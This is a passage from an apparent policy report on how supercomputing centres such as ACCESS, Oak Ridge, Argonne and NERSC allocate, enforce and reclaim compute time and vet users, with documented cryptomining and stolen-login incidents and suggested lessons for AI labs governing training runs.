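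| Project | Requested | Recommended | Award if NSF funds all three | Award if B has no NSF funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | 14.7 (73%) | 15.5 (77%) |
| B | 12 | 10 | 7.7 (77%) | 6.8 (68%) |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1.6 (81%) | 1.7 (85%) |
| Total | 44 | 32 | 24 | 24 |

The percentages show how much of its recommendation each project keeps. An equal cut would have left every project with 75 percent. When NSF funds all three, the recommendations multiplied by the size factors total 29.48 million hours. Dividing 24 million by that total gives 0.814, so each project receives 0.814 of its adjusted amount and G is about 0.19. If project B has no NSF funding, the corrected formula gives a G of 0.14, and B loses about 0.9 million hours to A and C.

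Real cuts followed the same pattern. Boudou and McKeon (2024), in *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, studied 711 XSEDE projects from 2015 to 2022 that had led to at least one paper. Projects with full NSF funding kept about 10 percentage points more of their recommended compute than projects with no NSF funding. Doubling the recommended amount reduced the share kept by a little under 2 points, so the penalty for size was mild.

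The committee's judgement reduced awards much more than the reconciliation formula did. On average, these projects requested 61.5 million processor-hours, the committee recommended 41.7 million, and XSEDE awarded 35.7 million after reconciliation. Boudou and McKeon also found no connection between how inflated a request looked and how well the project did in reconciliation.

They then used the formula to estimate how the cuts affected research output. The size of a project's cut depended partly on how busy the machines were that quarter, so two projects with similar recommendations could receive different amounts for reasons unrelated to their quality. An extra 10 percentage points of the recommended time led to about 15 percent more papers. The papers also tended to cover less popular topics and attracted fewer citations. The estimate depends on researchers crediting XSEDE for their papers,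 but it suggests that the cuts removed time the projects would have used well.

A lab could use a similar formula to divide chips among projects it had already approved, but cutting an unsafe run's allocation by a fifth would not make the run safe.

### Rules against splitting and trading

Because the lower tiers are quick, applicants have a reason to split their work into smaller requests. An astronomer who needs 6 million credits would have to write a Maximize proposal and wait for the committee to review it. Without other rules, she could instead file 15 Explore requests, each with a short abstract.

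ACCESS prevents this mainly by tying projects to grants. A PI may have one project for each merit-reviewed grant from a funding agency, and a PI without such a grant may have only one research project. Researchers who work closely together should submit a single request. The total for any one grant cannot exceed the Accelerate limit, even if the PI moves up through the tiers, so the astronomer can get up to 3 million credits with one grant and has to go to the committee for more. ACCESS also strictly enforces each tier's limit because requests are so easy to submit.

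Grants are a good basis for the limit because applicants cannot create them at will. But under this rule, someone with three grants can hold three Accelerate projects, worth up to 9 million credits in total, without review by the full committee. ACCESS seems to accept this because an agency has reviewed each grant. PIs may also open separate projects for classes and gateways, which are websites that let a community of researchers run standard programs on the machines.

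Researchers cannot transfer credits or machine time between projects. If they could, a group might collect several modest approvals and put the time into one large project that nobody had reviewed. A project also loses its unused time when it ends, and an operator may reduce a large balance when the PI asks for an extension.

A lab could set its limits per model instead of per grant, and count all the chip time spent on a model and its later versions against a single threshold. It would also need the ban on transfers, because otherwise a team with spare approved time could lend it to another team whose run the approvers had never seen.

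### Requests, awards and users before and after 2022

XSEDE regularly received requests for almost three times what it awarded. In one March round, researchers asked for 917 million hours and 150 projects shared 324 million, HPCwire reported. In a June round, they asked for 924 million and 138 projects shared 341 million, ADMIN Magazine reported in *XSEDE Gives Out $17 Million in Supercomputer Time*. These totals overstate the shortage, because the committee considered some of the requested time unnecessary. According to Boudou and McKeon, about 70 percent of projects were accepted in an average round, and most of the others succeeded later. INCITE rejects most new proposals, whereas XSEDE relied much more on giving projects less time than they requested.

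Large projects still use most of the computing time under ACCESS. White and colleagues examined usage from the programme's start in September 2022 to December 2023 and found that Maximize projects, together with large awards left over from XSEDE, dominated the use of conventional supercomputers. The smaller tiers had a much bigger share of the cloud systems, but those systems accounted for only about 120 million credits in 2023, compared with 2.6 billion on the conventional machines. The review committee therefore sees only a fraction of the projects, but their requests account for most of the computing.

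ACCESS has gained many users since its first year, when it counted 10,962 active individuals at 741 institutions. By June 2026, 58,952 people at 2,082 institutions had been members of a project with an allocation, though these later figures are cumulative, so the growth is smaller than it looks. ACCESS attributes part of the growth to its simpler requirements and to letting graduate students lead projects. Demand for AI computing rose at the same time, and ACCESS reports a 900 percent increase in AI-related project activity since its launch, so it is hard to separate the effect of the lighter tiers from the effect of AI. Total computing on conventional machines rose fairly steadily from 2014 to 2023, with no obvious jump when ACCESS took over.

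The tiers have probably reduced the reviewers' work. XSEDE received between 200 and 250 large requests every quarter, more than its committee could discuss in a one-day meeting, and passed the smallest to specialists on its staff. The meetings cost about $37,600 each, or $150,000 a year. ACCESS replaced the four meetings with two and moved them online. Many medium-sized projects also no longer go to the main committee. In one round, 41 percent of XSEDE's awards were for less than a million units, according to insideHPC's *XSEDE Awards Supercomputer Time to 155 Research Teams* (2016). Those units were roughly processor-hours, so a similar project today would fit within the Discover limit and need a one-page description.

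NSF's National AI Research Resource Pilot, which gives researchers computing time and other resources for AI, seems to have adopted ACCESS's software for submitting and reviewing requests. ACCESS lists the pilot alongside supercomputing centres that use the software.

Gateways are the main exception to the careful accounting of projects and people. White and colleagues counted 35,185 people who ran jobs through 25 gateways in those first 16 months, about three times the number who used the same machines directly. Each gateway runs its users' jobs under one shared account, and 13 of the 25 did not report who their users were, so for those jobs ACCESS knew only which project had used the time.

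## How DOE centres enforce allocations in the scheduler

The shared accounts that ACCESS gateways use would break the rules at Oak Ridge. Under OLCF's published computing policy, staff immediately disable any account they find more than one person using. Each job belongs to one user and one project, so the centre knows whose balance to reduce. Argonne and NERSC also charge jobs to projects, but the three centres differ in how they treat a project that has used up its time.

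### How a job reaches a project's balance

After the allocation committee makes an award, the centre records it as a number in a database. Oak Ridge keeps its official record of accounts in its own software, outside the scheduler. ORNL (2019), the laboratory's presentation to engineers who use the Slurm scheduler, describes how that software calculates each project's priority and passes it to Slurm, which now runs the jobs on Frontier. The priority depends on the programme that made the award, any penalty for exceeding the allocation and any boost the centre has agreed to.

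Users choose which project to charge when they submit a job, so someone who belongs to two projects can charge either. *Slurm on Frontier* (Hagerty, 2024) gives a sample script in which one line identifies the project.

NERSC publishes the formula it uses for its main machine, Perlmutter:

Charge = hours run × nodes held × priority factor × machine factor

At normal priority both factors are 1, so the charge equals the node-hours that the job holds. Users are charged for the hours the job runs, so a job that requests ten hours but finishes in eight is charged for eight. But they are charged for every node the scheduler sets aside, even if the program uses only one, because nobody else could use the others. Oak Ridge also charged for requested nodes on its smaller clusters, according to OLCF's *Job Accounting on Commodity Clusters*.

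A reservation blocks off nodes for one group at an agreed time. NERSC charges for the whole period, including gaps between jobs and time spent restarting nodes. On Titan, an older Oak Ridge machine, OLCF would cancel a reservation if the group used less than half of it for more than 30 minutes.

The priority factor lets researchers start a job sooner by using more of their allocation. NERSC's premium service is for scientific emergencies, and the PI decides which team members can use it. NERSC wants premium jobs to make up no more than 10 percent of all usage, so it raises the factor for any project that has used 20 percent of its allocation on them. Jobs that can tolerate interruption are charged at a lower rate after their first two hours.

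PIs can also divide the balance among their team. At NERSC, each member has a quota that the PI can change, so a PI can stop a new student from using up the year's allocation in one mistaken job. Oak Ridge gives no refunds, even for mistaken jobs. According to Renaud (2025), in *OLCF Best Practices & New User Overview*, it can delay the penalty for overuse, which has the same effect as a refund.

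### What the scheduler checks before a job starts

Slurm can enforce several kinds of limit, but administrators have to switch them on. *Resource Limits*, a manual from Slurm's developer SchedMD, explains the options. The basic check rejects a job if no record links the user to the project account and the machine. Other checks limit the number of nodes, the walltime, how many jobs a user or project can run at once, and the total computing time an account can use.

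The last of these can work as a hard stop. Suppose a project has 10,000 node-hours left and a member submits a job like Marsh's, which would use 2,500 nodes for ten hours. With a hard limit, Slurm would start the job and kill it after four hours, when the balance reached zero. Administrators can also choose a "safe" setting, under which Slurm starts a job only if the balance covers the whole run, so this job would not start.

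Safe mode protects jobs that have already started, even if administrators lower the limit afterwards. If a lab withdrew its approval of a training run halfway through, cutting the project's balance to zero would therefore not stop the run. The lab would have to cancel the job or delete the record that links the user to the account, which makes Slurm cancel all running and waiting jobs under that record.

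Users can also get around a limit on how many GPUs of a particular model each of them can have, because Slurm does not apply it to requests that don't name a model. SchedMD describes this as a design limitation and offers a short script that rejects such requests. Centres can write their own scripts to inspect jobs on submission, and Oak Ridge's engineers have used one to set priority by job size. A lab could use a similar script to reject any job above a certain size that lacks an approval number.

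### When the balance runs out

None of the three centres uses the hard stop for overspending. Renaud explains that Oak Ridge instead lowers the priority of projects that exceed their allocations, limits their jobs, or does both, so that projects with time left run first.

The 2019 presentation gave the penalties for Summit, Frontier's predecessor. A project that had used between 100 and 125 percent of its allocation lost 30 days of priority, and one above 125 percent lost 365 days. Slurm ranks waiting jobs partly by how long they have waited, so a 30-day penalty puts a job behind others submitted up to 30 days later. The largest jobs on Summit also got a 15-day boost, so one from a project with the 30-day penalty would have ranked level with a small job submitted 15 days later by a project within its allocation. Slurm cannot handle negative priorities, so Oak Ridge planned to start every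 project at 500 days, which is more than the largest penalty.

Oak Ridge's 2008 *Scheduling Policy* already included the 30-day penalty and limited jobs from overspent projects to 12 hours. On Titan, projects that had used more than 125 percent of their allocation could run only one job at a time. These penalties are strict, but a patient team can still get work done, especially when the machine is not busy.

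The *Queue and Scheduling Policy* of ALCF, Argonne's computing centre, lets an INCITE or ALCC project that has used up its allocation keep running jobs in the regular queues if each uses at least 20 percent of the machine. The project can do this only in the first 11 months of its year and only until it reaches 125 percent of its allocation. Its smaller jobs, and all its production jobs after either limit, go to a low-priority queue called backfill. A project with 1,000,000 node-hours on Aurora could therefore use up to 250,000 more in the regular queues. ALCF has set tighter limits in the past, such as 110 percent one December on an earlier machine, according to its *INCITE Overburn Policy Active on Theta*.

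PIs who need still more can apply by email, stating the goals they expect to reach and the time they need. Requests should arrive 15 days before the next quarter of the allocation year. The scheduling committee, the allocations committee and the centre's managers review them. Argonne does not guarantee extra time, and it tells projects that they have a better chance of benefiting if they use up their allocations early.

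NERSC is stricter. It finalises the previous day's accounts early each morning and then restricts any project with a negative balance, so a project can overspend before the restriction takes effect. Users with no other active project can still log in, but they can submit jobs only to the overrun queue. These jobs are not charged, but they have the lowest priority on the machine, and the scheduler can interrupt them after two hours to make room for others. Users who belong to another project with time left can charge that project instead, so NERSC relies on them to be honest about which project the work belongs to.

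Projects at NERSC can also ask for more time. According to meeting notes on CERN's website, one group ran out of CPU time on Perlmutter before its allocation year ended in January 2026. A member contacted NERSC, which added 50,000 hours. The group then wondered whether it could ask again if it ran out.

### Why the limits are soft

A supercomputer costs almost as much idle as busy. *The hard limit for how much computing time a project may use*, from Sweden's National Supercomputer Centre (NSC), explains that most of the cost of its Tetralith machine is fixed, not every project uses all its time, and unused time is wasted. Renaud similarly explains that Oak Ridge's approach is meant to keep the system busy when there is work to do.

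Nodes can sit idle even when the queue is full. Suppose Frontier's next job needs 8,000 of its 9,408 nodes, but only 3,000 are free and the rest will be busy for six hours. If the scheduler waited, 18,000 node-hours would go to waste. With backfilling, it runs smaller jobs on the free nodes, as long as they finish before the large job can start. An overspent project could run a 1,000-node job for five hours without delaying anyone. A hard stop would block that job, which would deprive the project of 5,000 node-hours of useful work and save nobody any time.

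Low-priority jobs can still delay other work. NSC allows jobs of up to seven days, so a project that has already used more than its allocation could start many of them on a quiet Sunday evening and block others for most of the week. NSC therefore stops projects at 1.5 times their allocation. NERSC instead interrupts overrun jobs, which works only if programs can save their progress and resume.

This argument is about avoiding waste, so it does not apply to limits set because of risk. A lab could safely let a team exceed its budget when chips would otherwise be idle. But if approvers had capped a training run's size because they judged a larger one too risky, allowing Argonne's extra 25 percent would undermine their decision. The lab would need to enforce the approved size with Slurm's hard limit, and could use soft limits for everything else.

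### Removing unused time

Some projects run short of time while others barely start, as NERSC's *Allocation Reductions* shows for GPU time in 2024. On 1 April, less than three months into the allocation year, 7.3 percent of projects had used at least 90 percent of their initial award, but only 27 percent were on pace to reach that level by the end of the year. By 1 October the figures were 23.9 and 39.7 percent. If the slower projects had kept their time, many would have wasted it or rushed to use it in the last few weeks, when the queues are longest.

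All three centres therefore take time back during the year. The table combines the rules from OLCF, ALCF's *Pullback Policy*, DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information* and NERSC's *Allocation Reductions* page for 2024. The percentages in the last column apply to the project's unused balance, except at NERSC.

| Programme | Date | Share of allocation used | Time removed |
|---|---|---|---|
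| INCITE, at Oak Ridge and Argonne | 1 May | 10 to 15% | Up to 15% |
| | | Under 10% | Up to 30% |
| | 1 September | 33 to 50% | Up to 33% |
| | | 10 to 33% | Up to 50% |
| | | Under 10% | Up to 75% |
| ALCC, 2026–27 | 1 November 2026 | 10 to 25% | 15% |
| | | Under 10% | 25% |
| | 1 March 2027 | 25 to 50% | 25% |
| | | Under 25% | 50% |
| NERSC, 2024 | 17 April, 17 July and 16 October | Less than planned | Half of the shortfall |

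The INCITE figures are maximums, and Argonne decides each case after talking to the PI. The rule could easily apply to Marsh. The user agreement and the checks on her team might delay the first full simulation until April. If the team finished only two simulations by 1 May, it would have used 50,000 of its 600,000 node-hours, or 8 percent. Oak Ridge could then remove up to 30 percent of the remaining 550,000, or 165,000 node-hours, enough for more than six simulations. Finishing four by that date would avoid any loss.

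#### A worked example from ALCC

DOE tightened the ALCC rules for the year that began in July 2026. There are now two reductions, and the second takes a larger share. The 2024–25 year had only one, on 15 January 2025, according to an earlier version of the page.

For example, a project might have 1,000,000 node-hours on Frontier, half the ALCC maximum for that machine. If it has used 80,000 (8 percent) by 1 November 2026, four months into its year, DOE removes 25 percent of the unused 920,000, or 230,000. Its allocation falls to 770,000, of which 690,000 is unused.

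If the team continues at the same pace, it will have used 160,000 node-hours by 1 March 2027. That is less than 25 percent of either the original or the reduced allocation, so DOE removes half of the unused 610,000, leaving 305,000 for the last four months. Together, the two steps remove 535,000 node-hours, over half of the original award. The team would still have almost four times as many node-hours as it used in either of the previous four-month periods.

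DOE does not specify whether the March percentages refer to the original allocation or the reduced one. If the team had used 220,000 node-hours by March, that would be 22 percent of the original allocation but 29 percent of the reduced one. The team would lose 275,000 node-hours if the percentages refer to the original allocation and 137,500 if they refer to the reduced one.

The fixed thresholds also give teams a reason to waste compute time. With 80,000 node-hours used, the project is just below the 10 percent line. If the team ran any job on 2,100 nodes for ten hours before 1 November, it would use another 21,000 node-hours, cross the line and lose 134,850 node-hours instead of 230,000. DOE emails PIs their current usage two weeks before each reduction, so the team would know how much more it needed to use.

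PIs can ask for an exemption in writing at least a week before the reduction, and DOE decides case by case. For example, a team whose code was delayed by a software fault could explain the delay instead of running pointless jobs.

According to Argonne's website, however, ALCC projects must use half their allocation within seven months, after which the centre will deduct any unused time above 50 percent. Under that rule, the project in the example would face a deduction at the end of January, between DOE's two dates. DOE's headquarters manages the programme and its page gives dates for the current year, so DOE's schedule probably takes precedence, but a PI with time on Aurora would be wise to ask which applies.

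#### Half of the shortfall at NERSC

NERSC compares each project's use with the project's own plan. Applicants estimate in their proposals what share of their time they will use each quarter, with 25 percent per quarter for steady use. When a project fell behind in 2024, NERSC removed half the difference between planned and actual use from its allocation. A project with 1,000 node-hours that planned steady use but used only 50 in the first quarter would have been 200 behind and lost 100.

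The calculation for later quarters covers the whole year to date and still uses the initial allocation. If the same project used 50 node-hours every quarter, the formula would remove another 200 in July and 300 in October. By then the project would have lost 600 and used 150, leaving 250 for the final quarter, five times its usual quarterly use.

Because this formula has no thresholds, a small burst of pointless work never saves a large amount of time. Each wasted node-hour saves only half a node-hour. But applicants could protect themselves by planning most of their use for the end of the year. NERSC anticipates part of this problem and says it will intervene with users and programme managers if the combined estimates put too much work into one quarter.

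When NERSC reduces a project's allocation, it returns the time to the DOE office that supports the project, and that office's managers can give it to other projects. A project that lost time can ask its manager at the office for more. NERSC doesn't reduce new projects' allocations in their first 60 days. Projects under ALCC, the Director's Reserve, and the exploratory and educational programmes are also exempt, although ALCC applies its own reductions. In 2024, PIs of other projects could request an exemption only from the April reduction.

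The dates and amounts change each year. In 2025 the first reduction was on 16 April (NERSC, 2025). The rule was simpler in 2008, when a project that had used less than 10 percent of its time lost a quarter of its balance in the first round (Verdier, 2008). NERSC has since moved to a formula, which suggests that it found fixed thresholds too crude, although it says only that the aim is to remove time more accurately from projects that fall behind their plans.

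A project can use less of its allocation because its software has become more efficient. A physics group at Jefferson Lab, a DOE laboratory in Virginia, had 200,000 node-hours at NERSC for 2025 and had used only 86,000 by late December. It had tuned its software at the start of the year, which reduced the node-hours it was charged. For 2026 it received 50,000, much less than it had requested. In an email to the group, Jefferson Lab (2025) attributed the cut partly to the low use. If that is right, the group was penalised for becoming more efficient. However, the award should be nearly enough for its next data set, so it may also have been a fair estimate of the group's needs.

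DiRAC, a UK research computing service, goes further and lets unused time expire every quarter. For a lab, the purpose of an expiry date would instead be to prompt a new review. If a team was approved for a training run in January but did not start until October, it might by then have better algorithms and new data, so the approvers would want to reassess the run even if nobody else wanted the chips.

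### Penalties for late reports

A project that overspends its allocation can keep running jobs, but one whose reports are long overdue cannot. Argonne has to report the progress of every peer-reviewed project, so it requires PIs to submit reports each quarter and at the end of the year. Under the current policy, ALCF's *Quarterly and Year-End Reporting*, the PI and all the project's users lose the ability to submit jobs when a quarterly report is more than 30 days late. After 90 days, Argonne disables their accounts. For example, the report for the third quarter of 2026 was due on 1 October, so a team that still hadn't sent it would have been blocked from submitting jobs from the start of November and would lose its accounts at the end of December.

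Argonne lifts the penalties within three business days of receiving the report, and a PI or user can appeal to the centre's director. If an ALCC project's final report is more than 15 days late, Argonne also blocks any new ALCC project with the same PI or co-PI.

Oak Ridge has a similar rule. It suspends a project's jobs when a report is one month late and, after three months, suspends every project member's login on all the centre's machines. The rule dates from 2012 and has not lapsed. The text on OLCF's website in January 2026 matches the archived copy of OLCF's *Project Reporting Policy* word for word.

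Suspending logins affects people who did nothing wrong. A student on two Oak Ridge projects would lose access to both if the PI of one had not written a report. This is harsh, but it gives the PI's colleagues a strong reason to press for the report.

The centres are strict here because they lose little by stopping the jobs compared with what they learn from the report. Other projects usually fill the idle nodes, and only the PI can explain what the time produced. A lab that approved long training runs in stages could apply this rule by having the scheduler block the next stage until the team had filed its test results. That would work even if the people responsible for checking were busy or reluctant to confront a colleague.

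### What the accounts do not show

All these controls concern who is charged and how much, so they wouldn't stop a member of Marsh's team from running some other simulation under the same account. The job's name isn't reliable evidence of what it runs either, because the user chooses it.

Oak Ridge allows users to run only work within the scope of their approved project. Those who misuse the machines can lose their accounts or allocation and may face legal action. The centre can monitor all activity and read any file without notice. Projects must list their software when they apply, and Renaud warns that adding a program later may require a review. The review covers matters such as licences and export control, but the scheduler does not compare each job with the list.

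Even a list of approved programs would still allow much unapproved work, because the same program can do very different work with different input files. A general simulation code, for example, can model reactor steel or an explosive. Likewise, a lab's approved training software could train a harmless model or a dangerous one, depending on the data and settings. To connect an approval to a run, the lab would also have to record the data and settings and check them when the job started.

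NERSC reserves its debug queue for testing code and forbids production runs there. It can suspend users who break this rule, and it specifically bans scripts that submit more scripts to the queue, since a user could chain short test jobs into one long calculation. The scheduler can limit the length of each job, but staff have to decide whether a series of jobs is really a test.

The quarterly report is the closest thing to a regular check on what jobs are for. It may arrive three months after a job has run. Because the PI is responsible for the report, it is more likely to expose a student's side project than the PI's own.

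## User vetting, and misuse that it did not stop

The scheduler cannot check what a job is for, so the centres rely heavily on controlling who can submit one. Vetting a user can take weeks, but in the best-documented cases of misuse, the culprit either had legitimate access or used the login of someone who did.

### From an award to a login

Oak Ridge vets a project and its PI before it vets the rest of the team. Marsh sends in a signed PI agreement with her application. OLCF creates the project only when the export-control review, the user agreement and her personnel check are complete, and her team cannot apply for accounts until then. Her Norwegian colleague's check therefore starts only after hers ends, and he would wait roughly 30 to 50 days in all even if every lawyer signed on the first day. Marsh hears about her award in November, so the whole team can be ready by 1 February if everyone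 replies promptly.

If the export-control reviewers find that a project will use sensitive or proprietary data, the centre's security team arranges a call with the PI to discuss how to protect the data. Oak Ridge also has a separate storage area for projects that use health records or technical data covered by US arms-export rules. On these projects, staff check the nationality of everyone the PI wants to add, and the PI must tell the centre in advance which network addresses the team will use to transfer data.

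Once Marsh has approved a team member's account application, the centre verifies the applicant's identity and issues a token, a small device that keeps generating new codes. The user logs in with a PIN and the current code, so someone who learned the PIN could not log in without the device. Some Oak Ridge accounts, in a category called Open, have only a password.

The centre refuses applicants from Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, and it forbids other users to run work for nationals of those countries. A Norwegian user, for example, could not run a simulation for an Iranian co-author.

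OLCF disables accounts unused for six months and requires every user to reapply each year. Between applications, a user with a token can join another Oak Ridge project by filling in an online form and getting its PI's permission. The centre already knows who the person is, so whether they belong on the project is mostly up to the PI.

At Argonne, too, every participating institution must sign a user agreement before its researchers get access. INCITE asks applicants to either centre to state in the proposal whether they will use export-controlled software and, if so, to give its classification number, so the centre can spot a problem months before anyone requests an account. INCITE gives no typical waiting time for Argonne. Access begins when the agreements are complete and the team has gone through the centre's own procedures.

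NERSC asks PIs to check their user lists each year. On 18 December 2025, it asked them to confirm which users would continue into the 2026 allocation year, about five weeks before the current one ended on 21 January. At Oak Ridge, users must reapply to keep their accounts. PIs have better information because they know who has left the group, but a busy PI may confirm the whole list without reading it.

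### ACCESS's new rules in 2025

Until 24 September 2025, people with no employer or university could use ACCESS's machines. ACCESS's *Important update* (2025) now requires every PI and user to have an email address from the organisation they list as their own, and addresses from services such as Gmail no longer qualify. Retired, self-employed and other unaffiliated people cannot lead or join projects.

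ACCESS also bars anyone associated with a country that the US government designates as a state sponsor of terrorism, or with an organisation on one of four federal lists. One is the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations. Another covers certain Chinese companies under an executive order of June 2021. The Defense Department publishes the other two, one of Chinese military companies and one of foreign institutions and talent programmes that it considers a threat to American research. Operators of individual machines can add their own restrictions.

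ACCESS closes the accounts of people with a barred association. Projects with unaffiliated members can use up their remaining time, but ACCESS processes no new requests from them. It also blocks all requests for a project if one user's email address does not match their organisation.

This can stall a project because ACCESS releases time in stages. Suppose a chemist leads a Discover project with 750,000 credits and has exchanged 300,000 of them for time on one machine. One of her eight users, a postdoc, moves to another university and updates his email address but not his organisation. Until he corrects his record or she removes him from the project, she cannot exchange the other 450,000 credits, request the second half of her allocation or extend the project.

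The rule takes little work to enforce, and blocking a PI will probably get a record corrected faster than a reminder from ACCESS would. But it also burdens people who have done nothing wrong. The chemist's quickest remedy is to remove the postdoc, who is still eligible, from the project.

The federal lists are harder to check. ACCESS makes the PI responsible for ensuring that every user they add is eligible and does not appear in any federal publication that would bar them. The lists mainly name organisations, so the chemist would have to know where each collaborator works and whether any of them has a second post elsewhere. ACCESS does not define what counts as an association. She also has little reason to look closely, because she needs the people she invited. At Oak Ridge, the laboratory itself processes the request for each foreign national.

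ACCESS attributes the changes to *Important Notice No. 149*, which NSF issued on 10 July 2025 to strengthen research security, but the connection is less direct than that implies. The notice's requirements for individuals, as updated on 24 November, concern the senior and key people on a grant proposal. They must certify that they have had research security training in the past 12 months and do not belong to a "malign foreign talent recruitment program". Universities must report each year any financial support of $50,000 or more from a source associated with China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. They also cannot receive NSF money while they have a contract with a Confucius Institute, a Chinese-funded cultural centre, unless NSF grants a waiver.

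The notice does not mention supercomputer accounts or email addresses, and most students who run jobs on a machine are not senior or key people on a grant. ACCESS's announcement also refers to NSF's guidance on who may submit a proposal, which is probably the source of the affiliation rule. ACCESS therefore seems to have adapted policies written for grant leaders to cover everyone with an account.

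Even this version depends on ACCESS knowing who its users are. ACCESS often does not know who comes in through gateways, and in those cases the PI has no list to check.

### The researcher who mined bitcoin

The new email rule would not have stopped the best-documented American case of misuse, because the researcher responsible was an authorised user with a home institution. According to the Office of Inspector General (OIG), NSF's internal watchdog, the researcher used two NSF-funded supercomputing centres to mine bitcoin, a digital currency. Miners earn new bitcoins by running huge numbers of calculations, so their main costs are hardware and electricity, both of which the public pays for at these centres.

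According to NSF OIG's *Closeout Memorandum* (2021), one of the centres noticed unusual activity on the researcher's account one weekend, including an open connection to a site outside the United States. Staff cut the connection and at first considered whether somebody had stolen his login. When they contacted him, he said he had started the processes himself as part of his research. The centre then found that the processes were mining bitcoin and alerted the other NSF centres.

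One of those centres checked his recent activity and found mining there too. He had started it from his home and office computers in another state. Both centres stopped his jobs and froze the accounts of his whole research group, including members who may have known nothing about it. His home institution then found that he had been mining a second currency, Litecoin, on its own computers.

The researcher used public computing worth an estimated $152,000 or more to generate about 78 bitcoins. In NSF OIG's *OIG Semiannual Report March 2014* (2014), investigators valued the coins at between $8,000 and $10,000. He claimed that he had been testing the computers, but neither university had authorised any tests, and both reported that he may have tried to conceal his activity.

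He lost access to every NSF-funded supercomputer, and NSF suspended him from all federal funding while the investigation continued. NSF OIG's *OIG SAR 51* (September 2014) recommended that NSF debar him for three years, recover the cost of the mining and claim the bitcoins once he had converted them. NSF proposed a debarment but eventually settled for a voluntary exclusion and community service, which he completed. The closing memo does not mention any repayment.

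He was never prosecuted. In 2014 the investigators cited too little evidence of criminal intent, and in the closing memo they cited too little evidence of unauthorised access. The second explanation shows why this type of misuse is hard to punish. The centres had given him an account, so logging in was not an offence, and he had broken only their rules on what the account was for. An AI lab would face the same difficulty with an employee who used ordinary access to start an unapproved training run. Its rules would have to forbid the run itself and set a penalty, because a rule against unauthorised access might not apply.

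### The contractor at CSIRO

In January 2018 the Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation (CSIRO), Australia's national science agency, hired a contractor to work on data archiving and software support, which gave him access to its servers and supercomputers. According to the Australian Federal Police's *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful cryptocurrency mining using CSIRO supercomputers* (2020), he altered data on those systems without permission to mine cryptocurrency, and was criminally convicted.

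He was at CSIRO between January and February 2018, according to Information Age's *CSIRO cryptocurrency miner pleads guilty*, and police searched his home in March. CSIRO had noticed that its systems were seriously impaired and reported it immediately. Police estimated that he mined about A$9,400 worth of cryptocurrency and cost CSIRO at least A$76,000. The mining took computing time away from medical research, climate modelling and the analysis of pulsar data.

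The contractor pleaded guilty in February 2020. That September a court sentenced him to 15 months, which he could serve in the community, and 300 hours of community service. His right to log in was no defence because the charge, unauthorised modification of data to cause impairment, concerned what he did to the systems afterwards.

The police do not specify whether he had full administrator rights, but his access came from a support job, not a research project. No allocation committee had approved his work, and no PI was responsible for him. CSIRO discovered the mining because it was heavy enough to impair the machines. If he had used 1 percent of their capacity, CSIRO might have taken much longer to notice.

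### Stolen logins in 2020

In May 2020, intruders used logins stolen from members of academic institutions to get into supercomputers across Europe. *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020), a bulletin from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reported that the attack affected nearly a dozen supercomputers and data centres in Switzerland, Germany and the United Kingdom, and that the attackers mined the cryptocurrency Monero. But EGI (2020), a federation of European data centres, mentioned mining only "in some instances" and reported no evidence that its own centres were affected. The intruders' purpose at the other sites is unclear.

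ARCHER, then the UK's national supercomputer, was among the machines affected. The University of Edinburgh, which ran it, found that the intruders had used a small number of accounts, and it shut out all users while it worked with the National Cyber Security Centre. In a statement published by DIGIT (2020), the university said there was no evidence of harm to research or personal data and that ARCHER would reopen on 22 May.

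In Germany, the network that coordinates research computing in the state of Baden-Württemberg closed five clusters, listed by name in Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers*. The Leibniz centre near Munich shut off outside access on 14 May, according to LMU Munich's notice to users, *NOTE* (2020), and the centres at Jülich and Dresden also closed machines. The Swiss national centre detected malicious activity and cut off external access too, according to Security Affairs. ITPro's *Supercomputers across Europe taken down by crypto-mining malware* adds a machine in Barcelona, based on a security researcher's blog. That is doubtful, because INCIBE did not list a case in Spain and would presumably have known about one.

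Most of the loss came from the closures. Researchers with no connection to the stolen logins could not reach their data or submit jobs, and centres with no sign of an intruder also closed their machines. Isambard, a machine shared by four universities in south-west England and Wales, went offline although its staff had found no evidence of unauthorised access, according to HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020). It kept running queued jobs for a time before staff cleared the rest and began installing security updates. By the time part of it reopened, staff had reset every password, and they had to update users' login keys by hand.

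News of the attack also spread haphazardly. *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport) gives a timeline from the academic who led the University of Bath's response. It starts late on Monday 11 May, when the university's supercomputing manager, who was on paternity leave, forwarded an email about ARCHER from a mailing list for UK technical staff. He was on the list only because Bath had a share in Isambard. A lab should decide in advance who can stop jobs late at night and how that person will hear of a problem.

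Nobody seems to have been publicly identified or punished for the attacks. When ARCHER reopened, every user needed a new password and a new login key protected by a passphrase. Edinburgh also began asking users to confirm their contact details once a year. ARCHER2's *SP Report 2Q2020* (2020), written for the machine's funders, describes the yearly check as a way to keep records current and find inactive accounts to close.

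In a later case, intruders took over dozens of servers at a partner site that processes collider data for CERN, the particle physics laboratory, and mined cryptocurrency for months. CERN's security office describes the attack in an undated article, *Computer Security*, and estimates that the intruders may have earned a five-figure sum in dollars. The site paid for the electricity and lost the computing time.

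Detailed public accounts of misuse at national centres from 2024 to 2026 are hard to find. Misuse may have become rare, but disclosure rules probably matter too. NSF's inspector general reports to Congress twice a year, which is why so much is known about the bitcoin case. A centre that quietly closes an account has no similar reason to tell the public.

### Which checks could have caught them

The three best-documented cases are different kinds of failure. The bitcoin miner was an approved user who ran unapproved work, the CSIRO contractor was an insider who helped run the systems, and the intruders of 2020 were outsiders with valid logins. The table shows estimates of whether each check would have caught them, inferred from the published accounts because no centre has tested this.

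| Check | Approved user, unapproved purpose | Insider who helps run the system | Outsider with a valid login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, employer and nationality | No | No | No |
| One-time codes at login | No | No | Probably |
| Closing unused accounts | No | No | Only if the owner had stopped using the account |
| PI reviews each member's usage | Possibly | Only if he charged a project | Possibly |
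| Staff compare running programs with approved work | Probably | Only if someone else did the comparing | Probably |
| Separate team reviews administrators' actions | No | Probably | No |

Identity checks did not prevent the misuse in any of these cases because they had correctly identified the account holders. The bitcoin miner was a researcher, CSIRO had hired the contractor, and the stolen logins belonged to real academics. Vetting can keep out people who should never have an account, but there is no incident to report when it does, so these cases are little evidence of how many people it stops. They do show that a centre needs other protection once an account is open.

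#### An approved user

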